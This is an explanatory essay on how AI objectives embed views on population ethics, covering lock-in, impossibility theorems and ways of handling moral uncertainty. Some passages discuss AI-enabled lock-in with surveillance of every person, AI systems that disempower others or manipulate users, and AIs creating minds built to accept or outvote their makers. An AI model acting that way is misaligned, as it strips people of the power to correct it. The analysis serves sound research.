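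*Story Imprinting* gives stronger evidence that training can carry over. In one experiment, characters in stories gave helpful advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. Kimi later chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time after stories where the characters seemed to like the work, and 16% after stories where they seemed to dislike it. Its preference for logic puzzles, which were not in the stories, moved in the same direction.

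However, the transfer depended on which characters displayed the trait. When helpful and dismissive characters had different habits, the model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A company could therefore write thousands of stories about concern for future generations and have little effect on the model if dismissive characters expressed that concern. It could also teach the model a view of population that it never intended to teach.

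These experiments show that models can give stable rankings of outcomes and that training can change what they recommend for the future, but none identifies any model's population axiology. To do that, researchers would have to ask models to compare populations directly, as in the addition, replacement and ending tests, using several wordings and an option to call two outcomes incomparable. They would then have to check whether the answers matched the model's advice in realistic cases, such as how a health service should divide its budget between fertility treatment and care for the old.

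## How a default could fix a civilization's population choices

A health service that dislikes what an AI recommends about fertility treatment can ignore the advice, or replace the system next year. The AI's population axiology would matter far more if nobody could undo its decisions. The case that this could happen has four premises:

1. Advanced AI systems come to make or steer the decisions that determine population, such as support for births, life extension, the creation of digital minds and the settlement of space.
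2. They do so by an objective with an implicit population axiology.
3. The results last for a very long time.
4. The objective produced or selected the people, or other beings, who are in a position to revise it.

If the first three are true, a view that nobody chose will determine how many people there are. If the fourth is also true, later generations will not be able to notice the mistake and correct it.

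### What AI systems could decide

Population size today is mostly the result of millions of separate choices, and small changes in those choices add up. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of the United States, which would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Nobody decided on its actual population, which is about a third of that.

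An AI that allocated fertility treatment or designed family benefits would be one of many influences on births. It could have much more control over the number of digital minds, because whoever runs the computers decides how many to create. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour, and reported that the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After two more decades at those rates, an hour would cost between a hundredth of a cent and 28 cents. Running 130 million such minds, about as many as the babies born worldwide each year, would then cost between $14,000 and $36 million an hour, though nobody knows whether these minds would have any welfare.

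Space settlement could also depend on a few decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that early settlers will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, partly because whoever reaches a solar system first may be able to hold it against later arrivals.

The premise about objectives is harder to defend, because many AI systems with conflicting objectives might share these decisions. They might then produce a population that none of them ranked highest, and competition between them could affect the outcome more than any single objective.

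### Could the results last?

Lock-in is a state in which a value or institution will last a very long time and is very hard to change. In 2021, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument for the importance of this century, partly because no in-depth technical report supported the idea. Finnveden and colleagues published such a report the next year. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would remove the main obstacles to a very long-lived institution.

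One obstacle is that people forget or reinterpret what their founders wanted. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind that understood its goals, and consult it about new cases. Keeping several copies and following the majority would protect against random damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.

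Another obstacle is that staff have aims of their own, and their values change. AI staff could share the institution's goals from the start. Their goals might still drift as they learned about the world, so the institution could often reset them to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise them. If an argument reliably changed the AIs' values, the institution could keep them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical progress.

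The remaining obstacle is other people. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. It would have the resources to assign an AI to watch every person, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. It would mainly have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival.

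These conditions are demanding. Someone must learn to give AI systems reliable goals, and most of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. If both happened, Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are more confident that it could store its goals and hold off rivals than that it could prevent drift. They stress that they are discussing what is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

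History seems to count against them, since Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. They reply that regimes have fallen because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and internal revolt, all of which could matter less after AGI. This makes past instability weak evidence about such a future, but it doesn't show that anyone will want a permanent institution or manage to agree on one.

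One reason to expect some lock-in eventually is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99% within 5,000. Lock-in could also happen gradually, with a government first making itself secure for a few decades and then for a few centuries.

Population choices can have permanent effects even if a civilization's values remain open to change. After extinction, no one would be left to reconsider the choice. A government that regretted creating a trillion happy minds could stop making more, but it could return to the smaller population only by killing them or waiting for them to die.

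### Who would be left to object

Only people who already exist can vote on whether the population should have been larger or smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, and that people who were never created can't do this. Members of a very large population, meanwhile, will mostly be glad to have been created.

The effect is stronger when an AI designs new minds, because it could make them content with the system that produced them, or so numerous that they win every vote. Finnveden and colleagues had such beings in mind when they defined lock-in. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined it as a state in which key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. But if a society's members have been built to dislike a change, it is unclear whether they are unable to make it or merely unwilling. Finnveden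 and colleagues therefore count values as locked in if it is very unlikely, whatever the reason, that any powerful actor will ever adopt different ones.

The premise is much weaker for ordinary births, because children regularly reject the values of the governments and parents responsible for their existence. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan regards the succession of leaders as by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI that supports births may likewise help create people who later criticize it.

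If an AI serves existing people by ending ageing, the people whose wishes it follows also stay in charge. Finnveden and colleagues list human immortality among the conditions that might together stabilise the world's values by default. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so long lives alone may not be enough to stabilise values.

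### Two paths

Suppose a powerful AI has the objective of maximising the welfare of the eight billion people now alive.

The AI first improves medicine and ends ageing. It helps couples who want children, but only because children make their parents happy. People who expect to live for thousands of years may feel little hurry to become parents, so births become rare. If the list of people whose welfare counts is fixed, children born later are never added. The resources of one solar system are enough to satisfy almost everyone, so the AI leaves the other stars alone or uses them for whatever existing people still want, which might include collecting galaxies.

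Now suppose the objective is instead the sum of all welfare. The AI works out which arrangement of matter produces the most welfare per unit of energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this could be anything from a planet that lasts for ages to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The AI builds as many of these minds as it can on Earth, taking energy from people who would get less welfare out of it. It then sends probes to other stars, where they build more minds and more probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10²² stars are within reach, so a hundred million minds around each would make 10³⁰ minds in total.

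In the table, each existing person has a lifetime welfare of 1,000 on the path that serves present people and 50 on the path that fills space. Each new mind has a welfare of 10. For simplicity, the first path has no births.

| View | Present people served | Space filled | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 × 10¹² | 10³¹ | Space filled |
| Average | 1,000 | 10 | Present people served |
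| Critical level of 5 | 8 × 10¹² | 5 × 10³⁰ | Space filled |
| Critical level of 20 | 8 × 10¹² | −10³¹ | Present people served |
| Presentism | 8 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹¹ | Present people served |

(Figures are rounded and leave out people who have already died.)

On the total view, serving only present people achieves less than a billionth of a billionth of the available welfare. With a critical level of 20, filling space is far worse than leaving the universe empty. Supporters of the two views therefore disagree about whether filling space would be a triumph or a catastrophe, and no compromise on the number of minds would satisfy both.

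Some of these verdicts depend on details. If the new minds had a welfare of 2,000 each, the average view would favour creating them. If the AI gave existing people everything they would have had on the first path, presentism would rank the two outcomes equally. The asymmetry could still count heavily against the second path. If one new mind in a million had a welfare of −10, there would be 10²⁴ miserable lives, and because the asymmetry gives happy new lives no weight, only the welfare of eight billion people could offset them.

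The length of the new lives matters too. On the total view, a mind that lives 1,000 years with a total welfare of 1,000 is as good as a thousand minds that each live one year with a welfare of 1. With a critical level of 5, the single long life adds 995 and the thousand short ones subtract 4,000. An AI company that starts a new copy of a model for each task and shuts it down afterward could face this choice, if the copies have welfare.

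The first path is easier to leave because its unused stars remain available to anyone who later decides to fill them, although on the total view every year of delay is a loss. The second path uses up those resources and creates beings with a claim to go on living.

### How much a mistake could cost

MacAskill argues that even a future most people would call wonderful could lose most of its possible value through a single moral error. He and Moorhouse compare futures with the best feasible one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy, free and at peace, with nature restored on Earth. On the total view, this society is too small to achieve most of the possible value. Even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of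 one that filled every reachable galaxy.

Besides population ethics, their examples are the treatment of digital minds, mistaken ideas about what makes a life go well, and the allocation of space. They suggest that such factors may multiply. If a future scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

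MacAskill uses this to compare two ways of improving the future. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. He doesn't claim that improving surviving futures should take priority, because nobody knows how much anyone can improve them.

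The model assumes that the factors multiply, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. If the factors were added instead, one bad score out of five could remove at most a fifth of the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the model by comparing it to the case of a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, which can spoil everything else. It is plausible that suffering can do this, but less plausible that the absence of additional people spoils a happy society of a hundred billion.

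MacAskill and Moorhouse count a future as less than half as good as the best one if it would be worse than a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. Someone who agrees that the common-sense utopia falls below half must therefore consider it worse than a coin toss that might end humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, and say that ranking a gamble higher doesn't mean one should take it.

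They test the conclusion on many views, including some that cap total value, and find that most of them require a very specific kind of future. But the test covers only views that can compare every pair of outcomes, so it leaves out the person-affecting views on which different populations are incomparable. On presentism, an empty galaxy is a loss only if existing people could have used it.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole approach, arguing that a theorist can't derive the best future in advance. It argues that value can't arise without variety, since people develop by meeting different ways of life. MacAskill agrees that choosing a particular vision today would be a great mistake, and wants society to reach a state from which it can find good futures by reflection. The objection is therefore stronger against an AI that fills space with copies of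 one design than against MacAskill's own proposal.

Even if these objections are right, a small population and a vast one are each an enormous mistake on at least one serious view. An AI therefore cannot avoid the risk just by choosing a population size that looks cautious.

### Reasons to doubt permanence

People may keep the power to change the objective. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution they could not later change. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. An AI that served present people's wishes would also have a reason to accept a new objective if they asked for one, but people born later would have no guarantee that it would do the same for them.

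Several powers with different values might also survive and trade. Suppose one group cares only about people now alive and another holds the total view. The first could keep the solar system and let the second have the distant stars in exchange for help with security or medicine. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a future with at least half the possible value. Trade works less well when one group wants to create vast numbers of minds and another thinks those minds would make the universe worse, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other.

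Another possibility is that present people will choose well when asked. AI advisers could correct their factual mistakes and help them think through arguments they now find too hard. Great wealth might also make people more generous, since someone with a million times today's income would soon run out of things to buy for themselves. The resources of distant galaxies would then go to those who could still use them.

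MacAskill and Moorhouse think this last point has some force but doubt that it leads to the right values. A wish for ever more shrines to oneself is as insatiable as a wish for ever more happy people. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, so wealth alone has not led them to spend mostly on others. They also expect people who start from different values to reach different conclusions after reflection, and many people to ignore conclusions they dislike. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, reflection moved people's answers towards the total view but did not produce agreement.

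The change in MacAskill's estimate shows how unsettled these questions are. In an earlier book, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade and reflection led him to raise this to 5–10%.

### Competition instead of choice

Population size might not reflect anyone's objective. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) contrasts a future under one dominant AI with one of many competing AIs. If many AIs compete, the groups that grow fastest may end up with most of the resources, and the population will be whatever those groups produce.

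A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to far outnumber another. If two groups start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the first will be about 17,000 times larger after a thousand years. An AI that maximizes total welfare always has a reason to expand, unlike one that only serves eight billion people who are already content, which has little. If both existed and nothing restrained them, the welfare maximizer would probably take most of the unclaimed space, even if it began with much less power.

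Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks whether good values would survive such a contest. He separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which everyone would prefer to spend less and could gain from an agreement. The second, harder problem is that some values may be better suited to winning. A utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them. But a group that valued expansion for its own sake might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like". Their holders would have no reason to accept a treaty against burning resources this way, because they don't regard it as waste.

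If they won, the number of beings in the universe would depend on what helped them spread. Carlsmith considers it possible that competition would eliminate consciousness, if unconscious workers were more efficient. Under any welfare-based axiology, a galaxy full of such machines would have a population of zero. But any intelligent agent able to reflect on itself may be conscious, in which case there would be many conscious beings, whose lives might be good or terrible. He thinks both questions are open.

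The theory has weak points. Carlsmith concedes that he can pick his competitor from all possible value systems, and that nobody may ever build one like this. Whether reckless expansion gives an advantage also depends on unknown facts about space travel and on whether a settled solar system is easy to defend. And competition may sometimes favour altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that patient altruists might save more and have more children than other people, and so gain influence, though perhaps too slowly to affect the first decisions about space.

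Competition and lock-in are partly alternatives, since the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have no serious rivals. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require restraining competition considerably, even though doing so risks tyranny or stagnation. The restraints he discusses include limits on reproduction and space settlement. Whoever enforced these limits would be deciding how many people there should be, and would need a population axiology to do so.

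## Stating the choice openly or leaving it undecided

A developer could avoid an implicit population axiology by choosing one openly, writing it into the objective and defending it in public. People could then object before the system acted on it. But no choice would satisfy everyone, because every population axiology conflicts with some principle that most people find obvious. Arrhenius (2000) showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions also has at least one of three counter-intuitive implications, and he has since proved related theorems.

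### Four conditions that form a cycle

Eckersley presents the simplest of these theorems, which has four conditions:

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people live at a high level and enough others live at a low one, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at a given level in between.
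- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the equal population is better.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with good lives does not make a population worse.

Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* reduces the proof to three short steps. The numerical version below assumes that FEW is a population that satisfies quality and that a million people are enough for inequality aversion.

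| World | Who lives | Total | Average | Sum for the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEW | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| MIXED | The same 1,000 at 101, and a million others at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 | 101,000 |
| EQUAL | The same 1,001,000 people, all at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| MANY | The same 1,001,000 people, all at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

Dominance addition implies that MIXED is at least as good as FEW. Inequality aversion implies that EQUAL is at least as good as MIXED, and egalitarian dominance implies that MANY is better than EQUAL. MANY is therefore better than FEW. This contradicts the quality condition, which implies that FEW is at least as good as MANY.

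Every axiology has to give up at least one of the conditions that create the cycle. The total view gives up quality and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view gives up dominance addition, because the million new people lower the average. If the original 1,000 are the people alive now, presentism gives up inequality aversion, since moving from MIXED to EQUAL lowers each one's welfare by 99 points.

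Some philosophers are happy to give up quality. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved a theorem that relies on avoiding a worse result, which he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, on the total view, a million lives of agony at −100 together with 101 million lives at 1 are better than FEW. Many people who can accept the original Repugnant Conclusion will find this much harder to accept. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could establish only a slightly weaker result, though he thinks it is not much less repugnant.

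*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) replies that theorems of this kind do not apply if the ranking takes account of the mental states of the people making it. People in a small, happy society may find a vast population with poor lives repugnant, while members of the vast population may be just as appalled by a change in which most of them die out. This is a good reason to consider how a population would come about as well as what it would be like. But for any one group of evaluators, a complete ranking of the four worlds still contradicts at least one of the conditions. The proposal also leaves the decision to whoever is alive when the ranking is made.

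### Why learning from people does not help

An objective learned from people inherits the conflicts in their judgements, as Eckersley argues. Suppose supervisors compare the worlds in pairs, and 80% of them choose MIXED over FEW, EQUAL over MIXED, MANY over EQUAL and FEW over MANY. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each world a single score, so it can't represent this cycle. If the developer asks about each pair equally often, the best fit gives all four worlds the same score, even though 80% of supervisors chose the same world in each pair. If the developer asks about one pair more often than the others, the scores differ, and the ranking depends on which pair it was.

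Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not optimise an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the disputed implications while ethicists are so unsure and there is no political consensus. He would rather make the objective uncertain.

### How much has to stay undecided

One way to do this is with a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of outcomes are incommensurable. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must be left undecided. Suppose only the comparison between FEW and MANY is undecided. MIXED is ranked at least as high as FEW, EQUAL at least as high as MIXED, and MANY above EQUAL. It follows that MANY is better than FEW, which contradicts the assumption that their comparison is undecided. The same happens whichever single comparison the designer leaves undecided, because the other three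 settle it.

A partial order doesn't satisfy all four conditions either, because Arrhenius's theorem also covers rankings that leave some pairs unranked. If FEW and MANY are incommensurable, the ranking fails the quality condition, which requires FEW to be at least as good as MANY. The designer gains only a ranking that never implies the opposite of a condition.

Eckersley also considers objectives that give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition in the cycle, so the chances of breaking each condition add up to at least 100%. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one of those chances must be 1/n or more, which is 25% for the four worlds. An AI that asked for help whenever it was less than 80% sure would have to ask about at least one pair, unless it was confident that one of the conditions was wrong.

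Without such a threshold, the AI might never settle on one world. Suppose four rankings are equally likely and each breaks a different condition, so each condition has a 75% chance of being right. An AI that always switched to the world more likely to be better would go from FEW to MIXED to EQUAL to MANY and back to FEW.

Eckersley also favors uncertainty because he conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with objectives that are both certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, whereas those with uncertain objectives will do so only to agents who threaten a wide range of objectives. If he is right, uncertainty would make lock-in less likely, because people would keep the power to change course.

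### What an undecided AI does

*What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) studies partial orders with a range of critical levels instead of one. An outcome is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If the range is 0 to 10, SMALL and LARGE are incommensurable, because LARGE scores higher at levels below 4.5 and SMALL scores higher at levels above it. If the range is only 0 to 4, LARGE is better.

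Suppose an AI with the wider range does nothing whenever neither option is better. If nobody else were affected, it would create only people whose welfare was at least 10, as if it had a critical level of 10, so it would not create someone at welfare 5. But if the births were going to happen anyway and the AI had to act to prevent them, it would allow every life above 0, as the total view recommends. Its behaviour therefore depends on what the designer counts as doing nothing. For an AI that decides whether to run digital minds, doing nothing probably means that none of them exist.

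An AI that picks either option when undecided can also end up with a worse outcome than one it gave up. Before anyone new is conceived, it might switch from a plan for SMALL to a plan for LARGE, and then to a plan in which the original ten people live alone at 7. Each switch is between incommensurable outcomes, but the ten end up with 7 instead of 8. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a remedy from recent decision theory, which is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up SMALL, the AI would have to stay with LARGE. This prevents the loss but makes the size of the population depend on the order in which the options came up.

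Lederman and colleagues also show that an extra principle would eliminate the range. In a version of their example, a coin toss decides who exists, and everyone who exists has a welfare of 5.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Dana, Eli and Fay | Dana |
| Option 2 | Dana and Eli | Dana and Fay |

Each person has the same chances under both options, so the options are equally good. If Dana's welfare were slightly higher under option 1, option 1 would be better. Under the extra principle, negative dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's. So either a world of three people or a world of one must be at least as good as a world of two. With a critical range from 0 to 10, neither is. Together with the other axioms, the principle allows only a single critical level.

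A supporter of ranges can reject negative dominance, which Lederman introduced only in 2023. They must then accept that a gamble can be better than its alternative even though none of the gamble's possible results is as good as any result of the alternative.

### Weighting theories by probability

A developer who is unsure which axiology is right could give each one a probability and have the AI maximise expected value across them. Greaves and Ord examine this method in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017).

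Combining the theories by weight requires a common scale. In one example, the choice is between a population of 4 people with a welfare of 50 each and a population of 16 with a welfare of 25 each. The smaller population is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. With equal weights, the larger population ranks higher by 87.5. But neither theory determines how a point of average welfare compares with a point of total welfare. If the developer multiplied all the average view's values by a million, the smaller population would rank higher.

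Whatever scale the developer fixes, the total view tends to dominate as the population grows. Adding someone with welfare 5 to a world of N people with average welfare 8 raises total welfare by 5 for any N. It lowers average welfare by 3/(N + 1), which is almost nothing when N is large.

Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a person-affecting view, using rough figures for two realistic cases. They assume both views value benefits to existing people equally.

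| Case | What existing people give up | What they gain for future people | How much more is at stake on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% of their lifetime welfare | A 1 in 100,000 cut in the risk of losing a million years of human history | About 99 times |
| Space settlement | 10% of their quality of life for a century | 100,000 inhabited planets, each lasting 200,000 years | 100 million times |

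The AI would therefore make the first sacrifice if the total view's probability were more than about 1% of the person-affecting view's, and the second if it were more than about one hundred-millionth. Methods that scale the theories to have equal influence make this much less likely, though some still allow it.

If several critical-level views have some probability, the AI acts on the average of their critical levels, weighted by probability. Suppose it could fill space with minds at welfare 10. If the total view (a critical level of 0) has a probability of 40%, a critical level of 20 has 10%, and the rest is on views with much less at stake, the average is 4 and the AI creates as many minds as it can. If the first two probabilities are instead 20% and 30%, the average is 12 and it creates none. A modest change in the developer's opinion could decide whether 10³⁰ minds exist.

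Greaves and Ord accept that some people will reject the method because of their results. The method also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, even for someone who thinks the total view is almost certainly false. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward that you are nearly sure he can't deliver. They think any correction to the method should affect only such extreme cases. They also think an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and other critical-level views a probability of at least 1%, which is too high to dismiss.

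This defence is reasonable for an individual who has to decide now, but weaker for an AI company, which would impose its own probabilities on everyone else. The method also produces a complete ranking, so it must break one of the four conditions. Greaves and Ord set aside theories with incomplete rankings, which include many person-affecting views.

### A parliament of theories

Eckersley briefly considers a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote against each other. Voting would stop an unlikely theory from winning merely because it has more at stake, but he thinks a parliament has the same problem of setting exchange rates and that the theorems still apply to it.

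The four worlds show why. Suppose the total view, the average view and presentism have one delegate each, and the original 1,000 people are the ones alive now. The delegates for the total view and presentism prefer MIXED to FEW. Those for the total and average views prefer EQUAL to MIXED, and all three prefer MANY to EQUAL. But the delegates for the average view and presentism prefer FEW to MANY. A majority therefore supports each of the four conditions, and the majority preferences form a cycle. This lets whoever sets the agenda decide how many people exist. If the chair puts FEW against MIXED first, then brings in EQUAL and finally MANY, the result is MANY. If the chair starts with MIXED against EQUAL, then brings in MANY and finally FEW, the result is FEW.

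Delegates could bargain instead of voting on one pair of options at a time, as groups with different values might do over distant stars. That could avoid the cycle, but the result would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. If no agreement meant no new people, the presentist could hold out for almost everything.

A human legislature could also reserve a fixed number of seats for representatives of future generations. These representatives, like any proxy for people who may never exist, would still need their own population axiology to decide how many people there should be.

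### Leaving population choices to people

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes don't settle a choice. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. A utility function has to rank them anyway. The paper also denies that rational agents must have complete preferences, because the main argument for completeness depends on disputable assumptions about how agents handle a series of trades.

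Its alternative is to align each AI system with standards for its role, such as being a good assistant, that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated. Under such a standard, an assistant might help a couple think about having children without steering them towards a larger or smaller family. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) applies the related idea of "thick" models of value to institutions as well as AI. People who don't yet exist can't help negotiate the standards, so this approach still largely excludes them, though in a different way.

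*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also favours tool-like AI systems, which have limited tasks and do not aim to affect the world beyond them. This is harder to achieve with a general assistant that runs continuously across tasks. If the assistant adds up its rewards across tasks, it has a reason to manipulate users into making easy requests. The paper suggests giving it complete preferences only among histories with the same schedule of tasks. Histories with different schedules would be incommensurable, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer one schedule to another.

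A developer could treat population in the same way, by having the AI rank outcomes that contain the same number of people and treat outcomes with different numbers as incommensurable. Lederman and colleagues note that a critical range containing every welfare level has this effect. The AI would then have no reason to steer population size, but it would also have no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations, since a world that ends early contains fewer people than one that continues. The developer would need a separate rule against causing extinction, and perhaps another against creating miserable people.

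Leaving the choice undecided would not prevent the AI from affecting births. If a health service's AI cannot compare fertility treatment with care for the old, it would have to pass the decision to a minister, who may have thought no more about population ethics than the programmers did. Voters can at least question and replace a minister. Passing on the decision works only if the AI recognises such choices, and it may miss those that affect births only as a distant side effect.

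### Doing without a single correct axiology

A more radical response is to deny that there is one correct ranking. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that welfare matters because people matter, and that valuing people as containers for welfare is a mistake. He compares creating a person to making a promise. Anyone who makes a promise should keep it, but nobody has to make promises just so that more promises are kept. David Heyd has asked what it could mean for a world with people to be better than an empty one, when the empty world contains nobody for whom it could be better or worse.

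On one account that builds on these ideas, ethics is about people's interests and goals. That gives fairly clear guidance when the population is fixed. When it is not, no objective fact determines how to combine the perspective of people who exist or are sure to exist with that of people who might exist. Someone who wants to do the most good may reasonably focus on existing people, on creating happy people, or on preventing lives that the people living them would regret. People with any of these priorities must still respect one another's goals.

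This makes some objections to person-affecting views less serious, because a person who has chosen to help existing people does not need a theory of which new people it would be best to create. It also suits an AI that serves many users with different ideals. But it is an incomplete guide for one powerful system. If some users want minds around every star and others want the stars left empty, respecting both does not determine what the AI should do. Arrhenius's theorem also applies to personal rankings. Someone who adopts the total view as a personal ideal must still accept that MANY is better than FEW.

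### What developers can use now

AI systems with limited scope already exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives theorem provers and robot vacuums as examples. Vector-valued rewards, which keep a separate score for each value, are one way to represent incomplete preferences. But according to the paper, it is still unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale.

The proposals for handling disagreement about population ethics are less developed. Eckersley's decision rules and Greaves and Ord's weighting come from proofs and worked calculations, not experiments with AI systems, and the critical ranges come from a theorem in welfare economics. The closest experiment to a parliament is Mazeika and colleagues' simulated citizens' assembly, in which nobody represented people not yet born.

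As a smaller, easier change, a developer could record "these can't be compared" as a separate answer and have the system refer such cases to people. Eckersley notes that some systems already let supervisors answer that they are unsure or indifferent, but these systems treat the answer as no information or as a near tie and still fit a complete ranking.
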